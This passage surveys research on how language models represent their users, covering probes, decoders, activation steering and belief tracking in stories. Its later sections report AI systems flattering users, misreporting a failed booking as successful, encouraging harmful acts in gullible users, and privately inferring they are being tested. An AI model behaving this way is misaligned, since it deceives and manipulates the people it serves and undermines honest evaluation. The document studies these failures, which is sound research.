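| Places in the United States, largest Llama-2 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City, largest Llama-2 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

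So Othello-GPT's activations do carry the effects of the flips, and a linear probe can read them if the labels are relative to the player. Llama-2's activations carry a good deal about where places are in the world that their names don't reveal. The results for New York show no more than a reader could get from borough names and street numbers. (Vafa and colleagues' objection still applies to Othello, because their question was whether the network draws on the board when it learns something new.)

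The floor depends on which simple description a researcher allows. A description that roughly estimated the flips would raise the floor and so lower the share recovered. Garg recommends choosing the comparison before looking at the probe's score.

One way around the problem is to train a probe on one kind of text and test it on another, where the same verbal cues no longer help. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this with probes for whether a statement is true, training them on statements comparing two numbers and testing them on Spanish–English translations. Predictions from wording alone scored 0.49, no better than chance, while the probes scored 0.97.

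To test whether a probe reads a model of the user, a researcher can keep the revealing words and change whom they describe. In their talk *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) asked whether their socioeconomic probe had found "a world model or a word model". They compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and repeated the comparison for a list of brands from Kia upwards. A probe that responded only to the brand would rate both speakers equally rich. They also tried "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car", which does give evidence of the speaker's background. They took the results as evidence for a user model. This is a better test than accuracy on the invented conversations, though it covers only one attribute and one kind of clue.

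### Decoders trained on what the model assumes

The dashboard's probes were trained on labels for what the user was supposed to be, which can differ from what the chatbot takes the user to be. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research nonprofit Transluce, presents a method based on this difference.

The researchers define a model's *revealed belief* as what its answers show it assumes about the user. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model recommends an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan, whether or not that is true. To measure such beliefs, the researchers ask the model follow-up questions at the end of a conversation, and a second model judges which value of the user attribute each answer assumes.

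They then set two tests for any method of reading the user model. *Consistency* means that the readout matches the revealed belief. *Control* means that when researchers change the activations to move the readout from "female" to "male", the model's answers change to match.

To make training data, the researchers listed 80 attributes and wrote pairs of prompts for each. In each pair, a hidden instruction reveals the attribute to the model, for example by saying that the user exercises a few times a month. The user then asks a question whose answer depends on that attribute, such as how many calories to eat a day. The researchers kept a pair only if the model's answer reflected the right assumption, and did so more strongly than its answer without the instruction. The second condition matters because models make some assumptions by default, such as that users are American. About 79,000 examples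 remained for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and about 110,000 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Their decoder is a copy of the model that they trained further to answer questions about activations. They feed it the activations from the user's message and ask, for instance, "What does the model think the user's gender is?" They leave out the activations from the hidden instruction so that the decoder can't read the answer there. Because the decoder takes questions in ordinary language, it can also answer questions about attributes it wasn't trained on.

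The most realistic test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and people who had also filled in a survey about themselves. With the smaller Llama model, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, against 56% for asking the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' actual gender. With the larger model, the decoder was right 47% of the time, while asking directly gave the right answer only 26% or 6% of the time, depending on the question format. Random guessing would have scored higher than 6%, which suggests that the larger model avoids stating the user's gender when asked.

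An accuracy of 61% is modest, but real conversations may not contain enough information for a much higher one. For example, one PRISM user asks how to pay off credit card debt, which gives very little evidence of the user's gender. In one of Garg's experiments, noisier data lowered a probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40, but it also lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about four-fifths of the headroom.

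The 73% figure is more useful for predicting the model, but it also has a baseline. If the model assumed that most users were men, a decoder that always answered "male" would match it most of the time. Revealed beliefs were also hard to measure in real conversations. When Choi and colleagues asked the smaller model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the user had said. They found only two requests that worked well enough (a Wikipedia-style summary box and an obituary), and only for gender and the smaller model.

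### Descriptions in plain English

Researchers using probes and decoders have to decide what to ask about a model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require a question. It uses two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, V, turns the activations at a single point in a text, h, into a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, R, is trained to reconstruct the original activations from those paragraphs. Training reduces the average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖², the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction.

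This formula doesn't require the text to make sense, so to get readable descriptions, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. The finished systems could account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions included features of the user that the context implies, such as gender or occupation, and did so more reliably as training went on. The researchers acknowledge that a language model that read the whole conversation would probably also do well on this test. The wording problem also occurs here in another form, because the verbalizer is a capable language model. If the activations carried only the fact that a user is a nurse, the verbalizer might add that the user is a woman.

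A more convincing case came from an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one example, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions called the user a non-native speaker whose first language was really Russian, even at points before the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began and almost never mentioned others.

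The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such data would learn to detect signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. The case is persuasive because the model's replies and its training data both support the readout, and because nobody would have thought to train a probe for "secretly Russian".

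The method also detects whether the model takes its situation to be real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of *evaluation awareness*, a system's inference that it is being tested, at 50 random points in each conversation. These signs appeared in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. They also appeared in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. Rewriting the test questions to look more realistic generally made the signs rarer. However, the method can miss evaluation awareness. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it found fewer signs than appeared in the model's written reasoning, even right next to sentences where the model said it suspected a test.

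The descriptions often contain false details too. A description of a text about Korean history, for example, named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims are more reliable when they concern broad themes rather than specifics, or when they recur at several neighbouring points. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they check by other means.

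### Readable information that the network may not use

For all four attributes, the dashboard's reading probes were more accurate than its control probes but worse at steering. For gender, steering worked on 24 of 30 questions with the reading probe and 28 with the control probe. The direction that best predicts an attribute isn't necessarily the one that most affects the reply.

Choi and colleagues found a larger gap between reading and control. They built one version of their decoder that reads activations from every layer and another that reads only a middle layer, and the two were about equally good at reading. They then adjusted the activations step by step until each decoder gave a new answer, such as "male" instead of "female", and checked whether the model's own answers changed to match. They usually did with the all-layer decoder but mostly didn't with the middle-layer one. A decoder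 trained on an older, more general dataset read some of the test conversations almost perfectly but was also worse at control.

They also ran the test in the other direction. They found 14 neurons that strongly influenced whether the model treated a user as French, and increased those neurons' activations while the model processed messages from users who seemed to come from elsewhere. The model became more likely to give the user's country as France, and the decoders' answers changed with it, although the researchers had never trained them on changes of this kind. This time, even the middle-layer decoder's answers matched the change. A readout that follows the model's behaviour through changes like these is much better evidence than one that only matches labels, and it may be enough for predicting what the model will do. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests doesn't identify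 a single "true" representation of the user, which may not exist.

An accurate readout can reduce a user's trust. One woman in the dashboard study got better answers after she set her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match who she was. Three participants found that the chatbot's replies became longer and more detailed when they made the same change.

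## Experiments that change what a language model believes about people

Researchers also change the information that a probe reads from a network and see whether the output changes, because the network may never use that information. A changed output proves little by itself, since a large enough disturbance almost anywhere in a network will affect what it writes. Careful researchers therefore predict which new answer should appear, compare the result with that of a random change of the same size, and check whether answers about other things stay the same.

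### Who filled which cup

The most detailed account of how a language model works out what somebody believes is about characters in stories. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses simple stories about two people working in a restaurant. In a typical one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. If neither can see what the other is doing, the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown".

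The researchers mainly studied the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They ran the model on two versions of a story and copied activations from one run into the other, using 80 pairs of stories for each experiment.

A language model reads the story before it reaches the question, so it doesn't know which facts it will need. Prakash and colleagues found that it labels the facts as it reads and looks them up later, which they call a *lookback*. For the question about Carla's cup, it works like this:

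1. The model labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the same goes for the containers and drinks.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores the labels "second character" and "second container", which serve as an address. Next to them it stores the label "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model carries their labels to the end of the prompt, where its answer will begin. It looks back for the matching address and retrieves "second drink".
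4. It then looks back again, this time for the drink with that label, and retrieves the word "coffee".

The best evidence for the last two steps comes from an experiment that uses a second story, in which Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with something else. The correct answer for this story is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the end of this prompt into the run on the original story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activations contained the answer itself.

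Copying activations from layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer". This fits if the copied activations mean "first drink", because beer comes first in the original story. Beer is the wrong answer to that story, and the second story doesn't mention it. If the model had carried the name of the drink to the end of the prompt at these layers, it would have answered "tea".

Some stories also state who can see whom. If Bob can observe Carla's actions, he knows what is in the cup, and the model uses another lookback to take this into account. The researchers started with a story in which the answer was "unknown" and copied in activations from a version in which the character could see. Copying only the activations of the sentence about who sees whom changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and copying only those of the question and answer changed it after layer 31. Between these layers, the answer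 changed only when both sets were copied. A lookback would produce this pattern because the sentence and the question must hold matching labels, and replacing only one of them breaks the match. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers could not establish exactly what the model retrieves in this step.

Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and also when they used stories from another collection. This is good evidence that the models follow a systematic procedure and don't just match familiar phrases. The restaurant stories are easier than Ana's, though, because their characters either know what a container holds or don't, and nobody has a false belief. The researchers also studied only stories that the model got right, so the results can't explain mistakes like the one with Ullman's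 transparent bag. Most of the procedure also has little to do with minds. The same two lookups could answer "What did Carla pour into the cup?", and only the step about who can see whom deals specifically with what people know.

### From characters to users

A chatbot usually has to infer its user's age or income from hints. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the dashboard research to several open chatbots. They examined separately whether the user's words change the chatbot's internal representation of the user and whether changing that representation changes the reply.

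For the first part, they removed single words from a user's message and measured how much a probe's prediction changed. For the second, they shifted the chatbots' activations along the probe's direction while the chatbots answered 120 requests. They report that this had the same effect as stating the attribute in the prompt. When they gradually raised the inferred socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the chatbot suggested also rose gradually. Random damage to the network would be unlikely to produce such an orderly change.

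ChatGPT and Llama wrote the conversations used to train these probes, so Garg's objection about revealing wording applies here too. But the researchers also tested the probes, without further training, on Reddit comments by people who had reported their own gender, and the probes were right 89.5% of the time. The probes could still be detecting words that men or women use more often, but their accuracy can't come only from quirks of the models that wrote the training conversations.

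The researchers originally included non-binary users but dropped the category because the invented conversations and the resulting probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Steering with such a probe would have changed the wrong attribute, even if it had reliably changed the replies.

### When stereotypes override what users say

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separated what users say about themselves from stereotypes about their interests. They built 14,000 conversations from templates in which a simulated user either states an attribute at the start ("I am a 16-year-old") or gives no personal information. Over the next six rounds, the user asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics are either neutral, like bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, like miso soup.

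In tests on small versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, stereotyped topics strongly affected the probes' predictions even when users had given no personal information. For Gemma, the probe predicted that the user was Asian in 98.8% of conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

When asked directly, with questions like "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of conversations. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that names and occupations can also act as cues.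 In four open models, these cues shifted the activations along directions that matched common stereotypes.

The probes identified a user's group more accurately when the user stated it, but stereotypes sometimes overrode the statement. For several groups, including white and non-binary users, Gemma's probe classified the user by the stereotype in 56–74% of conversations and by the stated group in only 24–39%. Llama's probe misclassified gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

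Neplenbroek and colleagues then steered the models towards the group the user had stated. They measured the effect by having the models complete a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is". The stated group became the most likely completion in more than 77% of conversations and, for many groups, in all of them. This measure favours the method, because the researchers had trained the probe on activations from the same sentence. But the models also mentioned the stated group more often in their ordinary answers. If the researchers steered too strongly, the answer deteriorated until it contained only the group's name.

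Steering towards "no information" mostly failed. It left the models' direct answers largely unchanged, and their indirect answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This is possibly because the probe learned "no information" from opening messages without personal details, and that direction may not cancel an impression that builds up later. If so, steering can correct a model's guess about a user more easily than it can stop the model from guessing.

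### The same conversation with and without cues

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) measured how much a model's activations change when a conversation contains hints about the user. GPT-4o wrote two versions of a conversation for each of 50 scenarios. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained a cue, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or a playground game. The other version had neutral details in the same places. Both ended with a request for five film recommendations, and neither stated the user's race, gender or age.

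The researchers tested how five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters responded to cues that the user belonged to one of nine groups. For each model, cues for four to seven of the groups had a significant effect on its recommendations. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues suggesting a White user did not change any model's recommendations.

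They calculated the strength of the internal signal as

s = ‖A_cued − A_neutral‖ / ‖A_request‖

Here A_cued and A_neutral are the activations at the end of the film request in the two versions, and A_request is the activation when the model sees only the request. The researchers used the layers that carried most of the cue's effect on the output and compared s with how much the plots of the recommended films differed between versions.

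The highest correlation was 0.87, for cues suggesting an Asian user in Llama-3-8B, and the signal there accounted for about three-quarters of the variation across the 50 scenarios. The correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.71 for the child cues and never exceeded 0.34 for the White cues. The signal was generally most informative where the cues had a large effect on the recommendations.

An observer could use a strong signal to predict that a model is about to depart from its usual recommendations, but the signal doesn't show why. A model may recommend films about Black families to someone who has been discussing Kwanzaa because of the topic, even if it has inferred nothing about the user's race. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations.

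Real users often give several cues at once. When the researchers combined two cues, the change in activations was close to a weighted sum of the changes each cue caused alone. In Llama's conversations with race and gender cues, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, where exact addition would give weights of 1. But the recommendations changed 28–38% less than the sum of the separate effects. If each cue alone moved the recommendations by 0.10, both together would move them by only about 0.12 to 0.14. Testing cues one at a time and adding up the effects would therefore overestimate how much a model personalizes its replies.

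The researchers then tried to remove a cue's influence. They averaged the signal over many conversations to get a direction v with length 1, and changed the activations h to

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Setting α = 1 deletes the part of the activations along v. On Qwen3-8B, this kind of intervention reduced the cue's effect up to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did. On Mistral-7B, the instruction made the effect slightly stronger in three of six tests.

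These figures make the method look better than it is. The factor of 9.2 compares a reduction of 0.055 with one of 0.006, and is large mainly because the instruction did almost nothing. The researchers also obtained it with α = 5, which reverses the part of the signal along v and makes it four times as large, rather than just removing it, so the model may be getting the opposite cue. Even so, scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 percentage points, and a random direction had almost no effect on how many of the recommended films were associated with the user's race.

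Removing one cue's influence without affecting another was harder. The researchers tried this in 18 settings on three models, counting the recommended films associated with each group. Films linked to the targeted cue became significantly less common in seven settings, but films linked to the other cue stayed unchanged in only three of those. In the best case, removing Mistral's gender signal lowered the share of gender-associated films by 17 percentage points and barely affected the share associated with race. On Qwen3-8B, removing the race signal lowered the share of race-associated films by 13 points but also lowered the share of age-associated films by 10. Side effects like this can be harmful. For instance, removing the age signal when the user is a child could also remove suitable recommendations.

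### Reading and rewriting the same user model

The direction that best predicts a user attribute often differs from the one that best changes the model's reply. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this problem by training a single compact representation to do both. The researchers first have a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user. They vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the probabilities the model gives each answer. These averages, b, describe what the model believes about the user, whether or not it is right.

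The researchers then use two copies of the model, and training changes neither of them. The teacher reads the conversation. A learned matrix A compresses its activations at the last word, h_T, into a *user vector* of 128 numbers. The student sees one of the questions but not the conversation, and a second learned matrix B adds the user vector to its activations:

v = A h_T

h′_S = h_S + B v

Training adjusts A and B until the student's answer probabilities are as close as possible to b. The student has no other information about the conversation, so the user vector must contain everything the student needs to answer.

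The questions cover 13 attributes, five of which are gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The others concern how the user thinks and deals with AI: trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, interaction style, intent, complexity of reasoning, emotional state, preferred kind of evidence, and whether the user wants the truth, confirmation or help persuading others. The dataset has about 58,000 conversations. Roughly 27,000 are real chats, and the rest are prompts designed to get around models' safety training. The researchers trained the matrices on about 50,000 of these conversations and kept the others for checking and testing.

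The compression loses little information. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the user vector matched the model's own answers 77% of the time, compared with 80% for probes trained on the full activations, which contain 32 times as many numbers.

To steer the model from "male" to "female", the researchers subtracted the average user vector for users it took to be men from the average for users it took to be women. They added the difference to the activations and asked the questions again. They did this for 86 pairs of attribute values and compared the results with steering that used the full activations or a random direction:

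| Model | Answers changed using the user vector | Using the full activations | Using a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector clearly works better, but the comparison favours it. The researchers had trained B to change answers to this type of multiple-choice question, while the direction taken from the full activations had no such training. For ordinary replies, they give no success rate, only examples in which steering changed the main character of a story or a film recommendation.

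Steering also changed attributes it wasn't meant to change. In Llama, steering one attribute changed 37% of the answers about the other 12. Some of these changes may reflect reasonable associations, such as the one between higher income and a university education. But if a reply changes after researchers steer a model's estimate of a user's income, they can't be sure that the income estimate was the reason. The steering directions for four of the attributes, including trust in AI and tolerance of its errors, were almost parallel, so the models may represent these four as a single general impression of the user.

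Holmov and colleagues also found that whether a model refuses a request depends on both the request and what the model infers about the user's intent.

### Stated facts and natural conversations

In many studies, researchers train probes on messages in which the user states an attribute, because the correct label is then obvious. Holmov and colleagues tested whether such probes work on natural conversations. They trained probes on messages that began with a statement like "I don't have much money" and continued with an unrelated request. On similar messages, the Llama probes scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On natural conversations they scored 0.43, not far above the 0.34 expected from guessing. Scores for the other two models' probes dropped similarly. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred better to the other kind of message. The Llama probes scored 0.70 on natural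 conversations and 0.72 on stated attributes, while the Qwen3 probes scored 0.72 and 0.58.

Repeated phrasing explains part of the drop. The researchers used only four phrasings for each attribute value, and the same ones appeared in training and testing, so a probe could score 0.99 just by recognizing them. The correct answer was also defined differently in each test, as what the user had stated in the first and what the model had answered about the user in the second.

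The result still raises doubts about earlier studies. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on stated introductions, so the probes may have been wrong about some of the later conversations. Their finding that stereotypes affect indirect answers, like the story about the festival, doesn't depend on the probes, so it is more secure.

### The default user

In each model, only about 20% of a typical user vector was specific to that user, and the rest was common to everyone. Holmov and colleagues treat the average vector as the model's default user. In all three models, this default user was a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions. The probes assigned high confidence only to the good intentions. The default depends on the conversations in the sample, so it may differ for an assistant with a different group of users.

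The blog post *What gives you away* reports that a single word can change the socioeconomic status a language model infers from a message. Adding a luxury word such as "five-star" changed it in 6 of 10 pairs of messages, while adding a budget word such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16.

When the user has revealed little, the assistant's default assumption about the user is a good starting point for predicting its reply. For example, if Ana sends a short, neutral question, the assistant may respond as though she were a man.

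The three models also represented differences between users in similar ways. On a measure of similarity where 1 means the same arrangement, pairs of models scored between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the conversations. The researchers then rotated one model's user vectors to fit another's. In conversations where the two models disagreed about the user, the second model's probe now gave the first model's answer 53–54% of the time, compared with 30% after a random rotation. So the models share part of this structure, although training all three sets of vectors on the same 13 questions may have made them more alike. The rotation test relied on probes, so it doesn't show that the second model's replies would change.

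### Small models and chosen attributes

Researchers chose the attributes in all these studies. If the assistant thinks Ana is in a hurry, a probe for gender or income won't detect that impression, even if it determines the whole reply. Holmov and colleagues note that their user vector contains only what their questions ask about, and that the answers may depend on how they ask. They also worked with a single layer in each model.

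Most of the evidence about users comes from small models. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Holmov and colleagues tested ones with 7 to 8 billion. Yan and colleagues included two with about 14 billion, but didn't try to remove the signals from those two. The 405-billion-parameter Llama that used lookbacks answered questions about characters in stories, which doesn't show how it represents its own users. Outside researchers can't change the activations of the leading companies' closed models, so only those companies can run these experiments on them.

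Larger models might behave differently. A model could infer that a user is wealthy and use this when recommending hotels, but ignore it when giving salary advice because it learned to do so in training. A probe would detect the same inference in both cases, but steering would change only the hotel recommendations. To predict such a model's replies, researchers would have to repeat the steering experiment for each kind of request.

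## Training experiments on what AI systems do with what they infer about people

Developers shape much of an assistant's behaviour through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes replies, each reply gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward often comes from people, either directly from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks, or through a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. Researchers can choose a reward, train a model on it, and see what the model learns to do with its inferences about people.

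### What approval favours

Ana wrote the office's quarterly report and has told the assistant how pleased she is with it. Her colleague has the job of catching mistakes in it. Each of them asks, "Is the report ready to send?" A total on page 3 is wrong. With invented figures, their chances of approving each reply might be:

| Reply | Colleague approves | Ana approves |
|---|---|---|
| "No, the total on page 3 is wrong" | 80% | 40% |
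| "Yes, it's ready" | 30% | 70% |

An assistant that can't tell the two users apart gets 60% approval on average by always pointing out the error and 50% by always saying yes, so training favours the accurate reply. An assistant with a user model can get 75% by correcting the colleague and flattering Ana. Only Ana approves of flattery more often than correction, so the assistant has to recognize her situation to exploit this. It then treats her much as the human simulator treats the people who label its answers.

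The same inference could also produce a better answer. The assistant could use its knowledge that Ana is proud of the report to begin with what works and then mention the total. If she would approve of that reply 80% of the time, the most rewarding reply would again be a true one. The result of training therefore depends on which replies the model happens to try, as well as on how people rate them.

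Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human feedback makes a model agree more with false beliefs. In their idealized version, training changes the original model's probability of giving reply y to message x, π₀(y | x), into

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Here r is the reward and β is how strongly training pushes towards it. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its replies, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction. Training raises the rate of agreement to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. If corrections score one point more instead, β = 1 lowers the rate to 8%. When agreement is rewarded and β = 1, a model that starts at 1% rises only to about 3%, so training adds far fewer agreeing replies if the model already corrects nearly everyone.

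With a standard reward model, an agreeing reply scores one point higher than a correction if people choose it in 73% of comparisons. Correction can still earn a higher average reward when most choices favour agreement. For example, if people choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average reward is slightly higher for correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions on which the user had pushed for a wrong answer. For each question, they told a model to write 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, and correction scored higher for the rest. When they then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the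 highest reward, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on the first group of questions and less often on the second.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the replies, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer replies that share it. They didn't test this, but users do rate replies to their own messages when they give a thumbs-up.

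### Measurements of sycophancy

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, found it in all five assistants tested. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

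The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared. They labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or empathetic, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful replies.

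The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply higher than a plain correction for 95% of a set of common misconceptions. The comparison favored sycophancy, because the researchers set the most persuasive of 4,096 sycophantic replies against a correction with no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than sycophantic replies, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Replies repeated a user's mistake less often when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of several, but more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be its only source.

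*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), counts only *inappropriate agreement* as sycophancy, where the model endorses a claim that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. The study first re-examined which replies people prefer. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues had sampled, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathers ratings from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

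The collections differed most on invalid claims. When users made such claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether human feedback rewards flattery therefore depends a good deal on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

Developers also use language models as judges, which can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking schemes for 20 desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each scheme and on one for the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the schemes for the desirable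 qualities, 36.9% with the schemes for their opposites, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The rate was higher for the desirable quality than for its opposite in all 20 pairs, but the researchers had chosen qualities that seemed likely to produce this difference. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the rate was higher for the quality in some pairs and for its opposite in others.

The largest effect came from telling already trained models about the user. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree inappropriately with a particular invented person, and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile made little difference, so the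 effect depended on the match between the person and the message. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no added material.

Even without a profile, the models inappropriately agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it. A system that had learned to predict approval would behave this way, but a model might also give in to an insistent message without representing anything about its author.

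### The GPT-4o update

Approval rewards have also gone wrong in a product with hundreds of millions of users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company recognized the problem by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

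OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

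OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict, a decision it later called a mistake. This account is useful evidence about a real product, but because OpenAI changed several things at once, it can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to the sycophancy.

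The trial users' reaction fits an experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI system that either tended to take their side or didn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic system were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet across this and two related experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic system more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that tests a new model by asking whether users like it could easily miss this kind of harm.

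### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when user approval is the main thing a system learns from. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whose earlier safety training made it behave well in almost all cases. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more of the best-rated conversations and fewer of the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process. They used four settings:

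| Setting | What earns good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Supporting the wish | To encourage it and even advise on how to do it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
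| A user asks about politics | Agreeing with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded this behaviour. That is plausible for the booking, since no user can see the tool fail, but much less plausible for therapy, where many people would value hearing a hard truth. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of *gameable* users, who would give good ratings to harmful encouragement. The gameable users had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence.

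Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers showed this with two messages that differed only in how the user's character was described. The model also learned to target gameable users when their descriptions didn't call them gullible. It needed only a cue that correlated with their ratings, so its user model may have contained little more than that cue.

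A 2% minority matters because the model can tell users apart. If it had to treat everyone alike, harmful encouragement would please 2% of users and lose the approval of the rest. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Training on user feedback lets it learn what works on each kind of user.

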